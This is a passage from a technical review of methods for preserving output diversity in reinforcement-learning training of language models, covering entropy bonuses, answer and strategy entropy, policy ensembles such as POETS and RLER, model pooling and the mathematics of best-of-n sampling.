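| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

In this experiment, differential smoothing and GRPO performed about equally at 64 samples. Differential smoothing was clearly better with a single sample and with thousands, where GRPO did worse than the model it started from.

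### What published training recipes use

Raising the upper clipping bound is the most widely adopted method, probably because it only requires changing one number. DAPO sets ε_high to 0.28, leaves ε_low at 0.2 and drops the KL penalty. Gai and colleagues built their mathematics experiments on a milder version, with ε_high at 0.25. GSPO, another 2025 algorithm, clips the probability ratio of the whole response, averaged over its tokens, and its upper limit is also slightly looser than its lower one.

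Fixed entropy bonuses are less common. Cui and colleagues note that most recent work leaves out both the bonus and the KL penalty. Developers who steer entropy directly tend to adjust the control during training. Skywork-OR1 was trained with the adaptive coefficient. QwenLong-L1.5, a model for long documents, was trained with a method that switches off updates from negative-advantage responses, depending on the current entropy. Jin and colleagues consider the core idea of this method similar to that of their own reweighting. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are available in the open-source training library verl, whose *Recipe* page for them repeats Cui and colleagues' results.

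## Whether higher entropy produces different answers

Entropy bonuses and clipping rules raise entropy or stop it from falling. Users and search programs need different answers, but entropy also increases when only the wording varies. In the pet example from the first section, one policy varied the animal and the other varied only the wording. Both had a sequence entropy of 1 bit, so an entropy bonus would reward them equally.

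Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, give a formula that separates the two cases. If i is the idea behind a response r, then

H(r) = H(i) + H(r | i) − H(i | r).

The terms are the entropy of the idea, the entropy of the wording given the idea, and any uncertainty about the idea that remains after reading the response. The last term is zero in the pet example because every response names the animal. The 1 bit of entropy comes entirely from the idea in the first policy and entirely from the wording in the second.

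An entropy bonus raises whichever kind of entropy lowers reward less, often the entropy of wording. Suppose a prompt asks for a holiday destination, and a reward model scores Lisbon 0.1 above each of three other cities. Each city has 16 phrasings with equal scores. If the reference policy gives all 64 responses equal probability, the optimal policy with α = 0.02 has 4.17 bits of entropy, 4 of them from wording, and recommends Lisbon 98% of the time. With α = 0.1, Lisbon's share falls to 48%, but a bonus that large also makes incoherent text more likely unless the reference policy gives such text very low probability.

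### Wording and meaning

Entropy tracks variety of wording during training. Jin and colleagues sampled responses to the AIME 2024 problems during four GRPO runs, with entropy bonus weights of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. They compared token entropy with an n-gram score, which multiplies the shares of distinct n-grams for n from 1 to 5. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, averaged 0.88 across the runs.

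So the bonus changes the text the model writes. Jin and colleagues' two measures, n-grams and SelfBLEU, both measure wording, so the correlation does not show whether the solutions differed. Also, if two quantities both fall over most of a run, their rank correlation will be high whether or not they are connected.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared base and fine-tuned models on sentence completion, mathematics, coding and story writing. After controlling for model family, task, prompt and response length, they found that entropy per token correlated nearly three times as strongly with semantic diversity in the fine-tuned models as in the base models. In base models, longer responses often became more predictable per token, and fine-tuning mostly weakened or reversed this pattern.

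They conclude that fine-tuned models turn token uncertainty into semantic diversity more efficiently. That is encouraging for entropy bonuses, which developers usually apply to fine-tuned models. But a stronger correlation makes entropy a better predictor of diversity without making the models more diverse, and fine-tuning generally lowered their entropy. The comparison also uses existing models, so it doesn't show what happens when a bonus raises entropy.

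Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, did test a bonus, after splitting token entropy into parts. They grouped connectives such as "wait" and "thus" with formatting tokens, and called all other tokens content. Token entropy is then the uncertainty about which group comes next plus the average uncertainty within the groups. When a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote its own solutions to GSM8K problems, content accounted for 62% of the entropy. The rest was uncertainty about whether to write a connective or formatting token, and which one.

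In small GRPO runs, final token entropy was 0.580 with no bonus, 0.610 with an ordinary entropy bonus and 0.655 with a bonus on content entropy alone. The content bonus probably raised total entropy most because a policy can easily satisfy an ordinary bonus by varying its connectives. Pass@8 was 39.6%, 43.2% and 38.0% respectively, and these differences were within the noise. The models solved only 3 to 9% of problems on a single attempt, so most groups of responses gave no training signal and the experiment could not have detected a modest benefit.

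However, the choice of connective carried about 1.2 bits of information about the next content token in the reasoning model. A model often continues differently after "wait" than after "thus".

### Token entropy and final answers

The clearest evidence against treating token entropy as diversity comes from Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?* They sampled 32 responses per question on mathematics benchmarks and calculated the entropy of both the tokens and the final answers. In two of the models they tested, token entropy and answer entropy moved in opposite directions.

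| Model | | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | Before reinforcement learning | 54.5% | 0.44 | 1.30 |
| | After | 65.4% | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | Before reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| | After | 61.3% | 0.29 | 0.61 |

This can happen when a policy varies its reasoning, for example by adding checks or reordering steps, but still reaches the same number. Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B, two other models trained from the same starting point, also show a mismatch. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy (0.16 against 0.23) but higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50), and the order was the same on all five benchmarks.

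The two levels can also agree. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) compares GSPO with a variant called GSPO-N and reports slightly higher entropy for the variant at both levels.

Answer entropy can fall because a model has improved. A perfect policy always gives the one correct answer, so its answer entropy is zero. But the results in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), which used 256 responses per question, suggest that training removed more than errors. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never solved, where the trained model had mostly settled on a wrong answer.

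Wu and colleagues also counted the questions each model solved at least once, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. ProRL solved 36 questions that its starting model never did, but failed on 163 that the starting model had solved. Chance affects such counts when successes are rare, but it should add to both numbers about equally. Coverage shrank even though token entropy rose and ProRL's training used several techniques to keep the policy exploring, including separate clipping bounds, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy.

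### Counting strategies

Final answers are a crude measure of diversity in mathematics, because quite different solutions can reach the same number. *DyJR* (2026) counts strategies instead. For 50 problems, a language model judge grouped 16 solutions per problem by mathematical approach, ignoring differences in wording, order of calculation and arithmetic slips. The base model, Qwen3-4B, used at least two approaches on 78% of the problems, compared with 12% after GRPO.

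A second test used database queries. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on five protocols for solving them, each marked by its own prefix, so that they could count the protocols without judging the text. After GRPO, the model used only one protocol across 32 responses for 95% of questions.

DyJR stores correct responses from the last eight training steps and adds a penalty when the current policy's probabilities for the tokens in those responses drift from their values at sampling time. The policy trained with DyJR used at least two approaches on 58% of the mathematics problems and at least two protocols on 89% of the database questions. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 34.1%, compared with 29.8% for GRPO.

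In the same setup, a standard token-entropy bonus left accuracy at 29.7%, and an adaptive bonus reached 30.3%. Raising entropy therefore did little for accuracy in this experiment, though each bonus was run only once. The experiment doesn't show whether it preserved any strategies, because the strategy counts cover GRPO and DyJR but not the bonuses. DyJR also put more probability than GRPO on the second and third most likely tokens. Token-level spread and strategy counts rose together in this case, where the extra probability went to continuations that had recently led to correct answers.

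### Entropy lost among wrong answers and right ones

Yu and colleagues split average token entropy between correct and wrong responses. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* gives the matching formula for whole responses. Write ρ for the probability of a correct response, H⁺ for the entropy among correct responses and H⁻ for the entropy among wrong ones. Then

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ · H⁺ + (1 − ρ) · H⁻,

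where h(ρ) is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome, at most 1 bit.

Suppose a problem has four correct solutions, and the policy starts with all four equally likely and 16 equally likely wrong responses.

| Policy | Accuracy | H⁺ | H⁻ | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 2 bits | 4 bits | 4.31 bits |
| More accurate, all four solutions kept | 75% | 2 bits | 4 bits | 3.31 bits |
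| More accurate, one solution kept | 75% | 0 | 4 bits | 1.81 bits |
| One solution kept, errors spread over 1,024 responses | 75% | 0 | 10 bits | 3.31 bits |

Dropping wrong answers lowers entropy by 1 bit and does no harm. Dropping three of the four solutions lowers it by another 1.5 bits. An entropy bonus could restore those 1.5 bits by making the errors more varied, as in the last row. A developer who watched only total entropy would see no difference between that policy and the one that kept all four solutions.

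In the paper's experiments, H⁻ was usually several times as large as H⁺, which means much of the total reflected the variety of mistakes. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) similarly reports that entropy falls mainly in wrong responses during the stage when performance rises.

Ideal updates keep the ratio between equally rewarded responses, so they would not change H⁺. Real updates rely on samples, and sampling noise lowers entropy on average. If two solutions are equally likely and chance moves the split to 60/40 or 40/60, neither solution gains probability on average, but entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97 in both cases. The next update starts from the new split. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective*, entropy still fell in runs that gave every response the same reward, which left nothing to learn.

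The conditional KL penalty acts on H⁺ directly. For each correct response in a group, the algorithm calculates log(π/π_ref), the change in its log-probability from training. It subtracts the average for the group's correct responses, multiplies the difference by β and deducts the result from the reward. If three correct responses have log-ratios of 2, 1 and 0, their rewards change by −β, 0 and +β. An ordinary KL penalty would change them by −2β, −β and 0, which discourages the policy from making any correct response more likely. The conditional penalty doesn't adjust the rewards of wrong responses or of a group's only correct response.

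In the experiments, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on MATH for 20 passes through the data. A conditional penalty with weight 1 preserved variety among correct responses about as well as an ordinary penalty with weight 0.3, and accuracy was higher throughout. Training with no penalty gave higher accuracy on problems like those in the training set, but performance collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder set. The conditional penalty also did better than the ordinary one on Apex 2025, but like any KL penalty, it preserves the lack of variety in the reference policy's outputs.

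### Bonuses on meaning and appearance

Another option is to reward entropy over meanings, called semantic entropy. In mathematics, responses are usually grouped by final answer, and semantic entropy measured this way makes a poor bonus. All correct solutions to a problem with one answer fall into one group, so the policy can raise its semantic entropy only by giving wrong answers. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, instead use semantic entropy to measure difficulty. They train first on questions where the model's answers agree and later on those where the answers vary. They combine this ordering with a KL penalty on low-entropy tokens and report better results than other entropy-based methods on six benchmarks.

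Ahmed and colleagues separate ideas from wording by having the model first write a short statement of intent, such as a few keywords, at a high temperature, and then write the response at a lower one. This raised pass@k on mathematics and programming problems. With a DPO-trained chat model, the method gave a better trade-off between reward and semantic entropy than varying a single temperature.

The fullest test of a bonus on perceived differences comes from image generation, where ordinary policy entropy cannot detect a loss of diversity. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied flow-matching models, which turn random noise into an image over a series of steps. In reinforcement learning, each step moves towards a predicted image and adds Gaussian noise of a preset strength. A Gaussian's entropy depends only on its spread, and training changes only the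 predictions, so policy entropy stays constant even if every portrait comes to show nearly the same face.

Their replacement, perceptual entropy, passes the predicted image and the noisy one through an encoder that responds to visible content. The bonus grows with the squared distance between the two sets of features. It made training unstable when used as a separate loss, so they added it to the reward. They trained FLUX.dev, an open image model, and generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts.

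| Training | Quality (ImageReward) | Feature distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Flow-GRPO | 1.38 | 0.54 | 2.8 |
| With ordinary entropy bonus | 1.36 | 0.53 | 2.7 |
| With perceptual bonus, weight 0.05 | 1.45 | 0.66 | 4.1 |
| With perceptual bonus, weight 0.10 | 1.34 | 0.78 | 6.4 |

The smaller perceptual bonus improved both quality and diversity over Flow-GRPO, and the larger one made the images more varied than the untrained model's but slightly reduced quality. The bonus added about 1% to training time. The diversity scores in the table came from a different encoder than the one used for the bonus, so the policy had not simply learned to exploit the encoder it trained on. A text version would need an encoder that captures differences in ideas equally well, but embedding similarity agreed only moderately with human judgements of variety in the creativity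 tests described earlier.

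## Training and combining several policies

An entropy bonus tries to widen a single policy. In a policy ensemble, each member can be narrow as long as the members are narrow in different ways. If every response comes from a member chosen at random, the entropy of the pooled distribution π_avg has two parts:

H(π_avg) = (average of the members' entropies H(π_i)) + JSD.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of KL(π_i ‖ π_avg) over the members. It is zero when all n members are identical and reaches its maximum, log n, when no two members can give the same response. Two members can therefore add at most 1 bit to the average member's entropy, and 16 members can add at most 4 bits. As with any entropy over whole responses, the added bits may reflect only differences in wording.

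### What makes the members differ

Reward-model ensembles serve a different purpose from policy ensembles. Several reward models score each response, and training uses, for example, their average or lowest score, which makes the reward harder to exploit. This training produces a single policy, which still concentrates on the responses with the highest combined scores. Earlier methods represent uncertainty about rewards in a reward model and then train one policy on it, while *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) represents that uncertainty through differences between policies.

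Members of a language model ensemble usually start from the same pretrained weights, so something has to push them apart.

| Source of difference | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Random seeds | Runs the same training several times with different random numbers |
| Data shards | Gives each member its own share of the questions |
| Resampled data | Gives all members the same responses, but with random weights for each member |
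| Reward weightings | Trains one member mainly for brevity, say, and another mainly for detail |
| A separating term | Rewards members when a classifier can tell which of them produced an output |
| A joint objective | Scores the members' responses as a set, so that a member gains by succeeding where the others fail |

Training policies with different random seeds takes the least design work, but it is probably the weakest source of diversity because every run optimizes the same reward from the same starting point. In GX-Chen and colleagues' task with two equally good numbers, runs with different seeds mostly converged on 1, so an ensemble of them would mostly have produced 1 too.

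### POETS: resampled data on a shared model

POETS stands for Policy Ensembles for Thompson Sampling. Thompson sampling is a method for searching under uncertainty. It keeps several guesses about which options give high rewards, picks one guess at random, and acts as if it were right. It therefore tries options that might be very good, and the results correct bad guesses.

The method relies on the rearrangement behind DPO, by which every policy is optimal for some reward function. An ensemble of policies is therefore also an ensemble of guesses about the reward, and nobody has to train reward models. Menet and colleagues show that GRPO, up to scaling, fits one such guess to the observed rewards by least squares. POETS fits several, as follows:

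1. Take one pretrained model as a shared trunk. Give each of 16 members its own branch, a small addition to the final layer, which turns the trunk's internal state x into a score for every token. Member i computes Wx + B_i A_i x, where W is shared and A_i and B_i are thin matrices. Such an addition is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. B_i starts at zero, so all members begin with the same behaviour.
2. Sample a group of 8 or 16 responses to a prompt, picking a member at random for each response, and score them.
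3. For every member and every response, draw a whole-number weight from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The weight is 0 about 37% of the time, 1 about 37%, 2 about 18% and higher about 8%.
4. Update each member with GRPO and a KL penalty, counting each response as many times as that member's weight says. The trunk receives the combined update from all members.
5. Use a much higher learning rate for the branches than for the trunk.

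The third step imitates bootstrapping, in which a statistician redraws a dataset with replacement to see how much the conclusions change. Suppose one response in a group scores very well. On average, about six of the 16 members leave it out and about four count it at least twice, so the members learn to favor that kind of response to different degrees. If the developer reuses old responses from a replay buffer, each member keeps its original weights for them.

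The fifth step stops the shared trunk from learning so fast that it overrides these differences. On three search tasks, the branches' learning rate was 100, 500 and 2,000 times the trunk's.

Menet and colleagues varied most of these choices. Without the Poisson weights, the members differed only in the random starting values of their A_i matrices, and the ensemble was less diverse. Raising the adapters' rank from 16 to 256 increased diversity, and ranks of 128 and 256 gave the best training results. Adding members helped up to about eight. On quantum circuit design, no strength of entropy bonus or KL penalty made ordinary GRPO search widely early and converge later, as the ensemble did.

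They also tested whether disagreement between members predicts the error of their average reward. On three drug-design tasks, the variance of the members' implied rewards correlated at 0.47 to 0.50 with the squared error of their average. Under their assumptions, a perfectly calibrated ensemble could reach a correlation of at most 0.58.

Sharing the trunk keeps the cost low. These are measurements for Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, using one GPU:

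| Members | Peak memory | Time to generate | Time to train | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116.0 GB | 81.4 s | 36.6 s | 118.0 s |
| 8 | 124.9 GB | 81.1 s | 41.1 s | 122.2 s |
| 16 | 135.5 GB | 81.0 s | 46.1 s | 127.1 s |

Sixteen members add 7.7% to the running time and 16.8% to memory, whereas 16 separate copies would need 16 times the memory. Generation takes no longer because each response uses only one branch. However, Menet and colleagues acknowledge that members that share a trunk may represent uncertainty less well than separate models would.

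POETS's gains over GRPO are clearest in search. After 8,000 quantum circuits, the best score was 11.52 for POETS with a replay buffer and 10.31 for GRPO. A simple evolutionary algorithm with no language model reached 12.93, but it needed mutation rules written for circuits. In a bin-packing task, single runs of POETS and GRPO performed about equally on the problem size used for training, with POETS wasting 1.02% of bins and GRPO 1.05%. On larger problems, POETS wasted 0.71% and GRPO 1.01%.

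The members are meant to converge. In the best runs, the divergence between them was near its maximum after 5% of training, then declined slowly as they settled on the same solution. Menet and colleagues recommend choosing the branches' learning rate to produce this pattern. The members also converged on a narrow range of responses, because the KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001 on two of the three search tasks). POETS therefore uses differences between members to find a good response during training. A developer who wants varied answers from the finished ensemble would have to stop training early or use a much larger β.

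### RLER: sharded data and a shared vote

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, designed RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards) for questions without an answer key. In RLER, the policies themselves produce the reward. A common substitute for an answer key is to sample several answers from a single policy and treat the majority answer as correct. If that policy is confidently wrong, training rewards its mistake, which makes the policy more confident and the reward for the mistake stronger next time.

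RLER instead pools the votes of several policies. Each member of the ensemble answers every question, and a response's reward combines whether its answer matches the pooled majority with the share of votes that answer received. Matching the majority counts for more when the ensemble is more confident. To keep the members different, Tan and colleagues divide the questions among them, and each member updates only on its own questions, using all members' responses to them. This made the members differ more than dividing each question's responses among them did.

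All members start as copies of one model. Tan and colleagues measured a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.014 between the members' answers at the start, because sampled answers differ by chance. The divergence rose to 0.071 after a fifth of training and stayed near that level. They also report a "diversity gain", the accuracy of the majority vote minus the average accuracy of a member, which peaked at 4.9 percentage points and ended at 2.1. This gain measures how much the disagreement helps voting, not how varied the responses are.

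The table shows how ensemble size affected a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on six benchmarks.

| Members | Responses per member | Average accuracy | Pass@8 | Gain from voting | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 37.5% | 52.8% | 3.8 points | about 2× |
| 4 | 4 | 37.6% | 53.5% | 4.5 points | about 4× |
| 8 | 2 | 37.2% | 54.0% | 5.1 points | about 8× |
| 4 | 8 | 37.9% | 53.7% | 4.6 points | about 4× |

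Increasing the ensemble from two members to eight, with the same total number of responses, quadruples the memory and raises pass@8 by 1.2 points. Computation hardly changes, and Tan and colleagues estimate that it is about a fifth lower than for a single policy because RLER discards some responses before the update. They recommend two members.

Coverage still fell, and the untrained model's pass@8 of 54.8% was higher than that of any of these ensembles. On a synthetic arithmetic task with a smaller model, training an ensemble of four policies lowered pass@16 from 89.2% to 75.8%. Methods that used one policy's own judgement ended between 60% and 71%, and training with the answer key ended at 95.5%. Pooled votes seem to limit the narrowing that self-reward causes, and a correct reward avoids it on this task.

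After training, Tan and colleagues merge the members' weights into one model. Serving it takes the same resources as serving any single model, but the deployed system has only one policy to sample from.

### One response from each member

When a user or search program draws several responses, the way the system picks ensemble members affects how many kinds of response appear. Suppose a problem has five kinds of solution. If a single policy gives each kind with equal probability, five draws cover all five only 5!/5⁵ = 3.84% of the time, because the draws usually include repeats. Five policies that each give a different kind, sampled once each, always cover all five.

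In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) train members for this use. They keep the language model frozen and give each of five members its own LoRA adapter, this time with no shared trainable part. Each member writes one response per problem. If m of the five responses are correct, the algorithm picks one correct response at random and gives it an advantage of 1 − m/5. All other responses get an advantage of zero.

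This rule makes members specialise without an explicit reward for diversity. A member that succeeds alone gets an advantage of 0.8. If four members succeed, each has a one-in-four chance of getting 0.2, or 0.05 on average, which is one-sixteenth as much.

Mahajan and colleagues tested the method on simple arithmetic, logic puzzles, Sudoku and school mathematics, using small models. Pass@5 was higher on all four tasks than with five samples from one policy trained with the same rule, and on Sudoku it increased from 74.2% to 80.3%. Extra parameters do not explain the Sudoku gain, since a single adapter with five times the rank also scored 74.2%. The researchers also trained five single policies independently, with the same total computation, and their pooled responses solved fewer Sudokus than those of the jointly trained members. When each adapter gave its most likely answer, only 6% of the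 Sudokus were solved by all five adapters, while 44% were solved by exactly one.

Two of their results limit where the method is useful. Single-attempt accuracy was lower than with the ordinary policy on most tasks, as expected if each member is good at only some problems. And when they picked a member at random for each of the five responses, the ensemble did worse than the ordinary policy on three of the four tasks. A search program with a checker can avoid random selection by calling every member once, but a chat service that sends each user to a random member would give many of them one that specializes in the wrong kind of problem.

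Training takes about as much compute as training one policy, because only the rewarded response needs the compute-heavy backward pass. Serving needs one copy of the model plus five small adapters, and the number of generated responses stays at five.

In mode-conditioned training, the developer uses prompt labels instead of separate adapters and teaches one model to respond differently under each label. UpSkill, a 2026 method by Shah and colleagues, learns distinguishable skills and draws one response from each. It adds a reward based on mutual information, which here measures how well an observer could guess the skill from the response. A policy could earn that reward by starting each skill's responses with a different phrase, because mutual information does not itself favour differences in substance. Mahajan and colleagues compared their own method with UpSkill on the arithmetic task that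 Shah and colleagues had introduced. The members trained with their method had higher pass@5 and used about as varied a mix of operators, and even their single-policy baseline beat UpSkill. This evidence covers one small task and comes from the developers of the competing method.

These methods all use one base model, so each policy lacks whatever that model's pretraining and fine-tuning left out. Training one model to write a varied set of answers in a single response has the same limitation.

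### Pooling models that already exist

Models from different developers have different training data, which might make them a better source of variety. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models from four families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each prompt, they asked each model to list as many answers as it could, and collected 50 answers per model. They removed repeats with the NoveltyBench classifier and used a reward model to rate each remaining answer from 1 to 10. Diversity coverage is the sum of these ratings divided by 500, which is the total for 50 different answers all rated 10.

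No model did best on every prompt. On 30% of about 1,000 real user prompts, the best model led the runner-up by less than 5%, and more than five models each led by at least 5% on at least 5% of the prompts. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a router, a small network that predicts from the prompt which model will have the highest coverage. The table gives results on held-out prompts.

| Choice of model | Distinct answers out of 50 | Their average quality | Diversity coverage |
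|---|---|---|---|
| Random for each prompt | 27.8 | 3.6 | 18.1% |
| Best single model overall | 42.6 | 2.9 | 23.8% |
| Learned router | 38.1 | 3.5 | 26.3% |
| Learned router, two models | 38.4 | 3.6 | 26.7% |
| Best model for each prompt | 38.8 | 4.4 | 33.0% |
| Best pair for each prompt | 40.7 | 4.5 | 35.8% |

The last two rows assume an oracle that already knows every model's score. The learned router closes about a quarter of the gap between the best single model and the oracle, and it picked the right model for only 24% of prompts. Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, because the oracle takes the highest of 18 measured scores, some of which are high by chance. A fresh set of answers would probably score lower.

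On a second set of prompts, unlike those used for training, the same router reached 39.3%, not significantly better than the best single model's 38.6%. A version that encoded the prompt with a separate network reached 40.7%, a significant gain. Routers also failed to transfer when the models were asked for answers in a different way than in training. The router trained on lists scored 14.8% when the models gave one answer at a time, below the best single model's 18.5%.

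Oddly, the best single model by this measure was a version of OLMo 2 with only 1 billion parameters. Its answers were mediocre but rarely repeated, and the score counts two answers rated 3 the same as one rated 6. GPT-5.4 gave 27 distinct answers of higher quality and scored 21.1%. A user who reads only a few of the answers would probably prefer GPT-5.4's.

Pooling many models did not help further. In a small test on ten prompts, Liu and colleagues split the 50 answers evenly among the top models, varying the number from one to all 18. Coverage was 27.1% with one model, 27.0% with two and 22.5% with all 18. Mixing randomly chosen models raised coverage from 20.9% with one to 24.3% with 18, so pooling may be reasonable when one cannot tell which model is best.

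One likely reason for the small gains is that the models resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different language models give similar answers to open-ended questions. If two models each recommend Lisbon nine times out of ten, so does their mixture, and asking both is little better than asking one twice. Liu and colleagues' ten-prompt test fits this finding. With all 18 models in the pool, each contributed only two or three answers, yet just 35 to 37 of the 50 were distinct. A model seldom repeats itself within three answers, so most of the repeats must have come from different models. The small OLMo model alone gave 47 distinct answers to the same prompts.

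The two studies are compatible. Models can differ in how many distinct answers they give to a prompt even when their answers largely overlap. A router can take advantage of the difference in number, but pooling needs models that give different answers from one another. Developers who want the most from a pool should therefore choose models whose answers overlap least, and choosing models from different companies does not guarantee low overlap.

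Pooling needs no training, but serving the pool takes a lot of memory and time. The 18 models total about 280 billion parameters, which take up about 560 GB at 16 bits each, compared with 16 GB for one 8-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues ran the models one after another instead of keeping them all loaded. Their router took two to three times as long per prompt as the best single model, which has 1 billion parameters, mainly because the router often chose larger models. Running every model to find the true best one for each prompt took up to 19 times as long as using the router.

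### Mixing two models within a response

A developer who has trained a policy with reinforcement learning already has a second model, the base model it started from. The trained model is more accurate on a single attempt, but the base model catches up when both get many attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) combine the two using RL-REPLACE. At each step, both models score the possible next tokens. If both rank the same token first, the system samples from the base model. Otherwise, it uses the trained model's first choice.

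The first choices differed at only about 4% of positions, so the base model wrote the other 96% of the text. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 120 AIME problems. They also tried a simpler mixture that took each whole response from the trained model with probability 0.92 and otherwise from the base model. They chose 0.92 so that the mixture would match RL-REPLACE's performance on a single attempt.

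| Model size | Policy | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@128 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| 4B | Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| 4B | Mixture of whole responses | 19.0% | 38.8% | – | 61.5% |
| 4B | RL-REPLACE | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| 8B | Base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| 8B | Trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 60.6% | 66.8% |
| 8B | RL-REPLACE | 27.2% | 51.7% | 64.2% | 72.5% |

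RL-REPLACE keeps nearly all of the trained model's single-attempt accuracy and solves more problems with 256 attempts. For the 4B models, it leads the trained model by 6.1 points at 256 attempts (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). It leads the base model by 5.9 points, but that interval just includes zero.

The mixture of whole responses does worse because only about 20 of its 256 attempts come from the base model, which solves around a third of the problems with about 20 attempts. In RL-REPLACE, the base model contributes to every attempt. Across 16 responses to a problem, the base model wrote 15.6 different openings on average, RL-REPLACE 9.7 and the trained model 3.2. The numbers of different final answers were closer, at 9.4, 8.8 and 8.0 respectively.

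These comparisons are based on the number of attempts, but each RL-REPLACE attempt runs two models at every token, so 128 attempts need about as many model runs as 256 attempts by the trained model. When the number of model runs is roughly equal, RL-REPLACE loses its advantage. It scores 61.0% against the trained model's 61.4% for the 4B models, and 64.2% against 66.8% for the 8B models. It also requires keeping both models in memory. Zhang and colleagues describe RL-REPLACE as a way to study what training changed, and do not recommend it as a practical decoding method.

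### When members differ too much

Most of the results so far suggest that members should differ more, but evidence from robotics shows that there is a limit when members learn from each other's experience. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, studied training in tens of thousands of simulated environments at once. They built on SAPG, an earlier method in which one leader policy learns from its own actions and those of several followers. The leader weights each follower's action by π_leader/π_follower, the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give it, to correct for the follower having chosen it.

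If the policies are very different, a few actions get nearly all the weight. For example, a follower might choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, while the leader does the reverse. In 100 samples from the follower, each of the 90 As has a weight of 0.11 and each of the 10 Bs has a weight of 9. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 12, so the leader learns about as much as it would from 12 of its own actions. If the follower's probabilities are 60/40 and the leader's are 50/50, the effective sample size is 96.

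Shitanda and colleagues prove that the average distance of this ratio from 1 is at most √(2 · KL(π_follower ‖ π_leader)). They also show that PPO's clipping rule can distort the leader's updates more when the ratio is further from 1. In SAPG, some followers drifted far from the leader and slowed its learning. An entropy bonus improved exploration but often increased the drift.

Coupled Policy Optimization adds a KL constraint that keeps each follower policy near the leader. This could make the followers too similar, so they get a reward when a classifier can tell them apart. The method learned faster and reached better final performance than SAPG, ordinary PPO and a population-based method on several tasks, including manipulation with a robotic hand.

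The same problem could arise in POETS and RLER, because their members also train on each other's responses. It does not affect Mahajan and colleagues' adapters, which each learn only from their own. POETS still trained well when the divergence between members was near its maximum, probably because it measures divergence over whole responses, where small differences add up. If two members differ by a KL divergence of only 0.05 per token, the total over 500 tokens is 25. Their whole responses are then almost completely distinguishable, even though their next-token choices remain close.

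## What best-of-n sampling draws, keeps and costs

An ensemble gets its variety from several policies. Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates independently from one policy and keeps only the highest-scoring one.

### The distribution that selection produces

Write π_ref for the sampled model, which in most studies is the reference policy, and F(r) for the share of its responses that score r or less. The kept response scores r or less only if all n candidates do, which happens with probability F(r)^n. From this, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of keeping response y. It is F(r(y))^n minus the nth power of the share of responses that score strictly lower. If every single response is very improbable, as long texts are, this becomes

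π_n(y) = π_ref(y) · n · F(r(y))^(n−1).

The factor after π_ref(y) is the amount by which selection multiplies a response's probability.

| Where the response ranks by score | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.5 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |
| 90th percentile | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.0002 |
| 99th percentile | 3.9 | 13.8 | 36 |
| 99.9th percentile | 4.0 | 15.8 | 113 |

Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on the response's reward rank, so stretching the reward scale doesn't change it. With 16 candidates, selection almost eliminates the lower half of the model's responses, but the factor is only 15% larger at the 99.9th percentile than at the 99th. The factor never exceeds n, whereas the corresponding factor in RLHF can be far larger when β is small.

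The two methods are still closely related. Putting the reward log F(r) and β = 1/(n − 1) into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives the best-of-n distribution. Best-of-16 is therefore what perfect RLHF would produce with this reward, which flattens out at the top, and a β of about 0.07. Best-of-n also shares a weakness with RLHF. When a checker gives every correct answer the same score and the system breaks ties at random, the correct answers keep the proportions they had in π_ref.

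### Divergence and diminishing returns

The divergence from the sampled model takes only a few steps to work out. For a response drawn from π_ref, the rank u = F(r) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After selection, u has density n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u is −1/n. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)), so

KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

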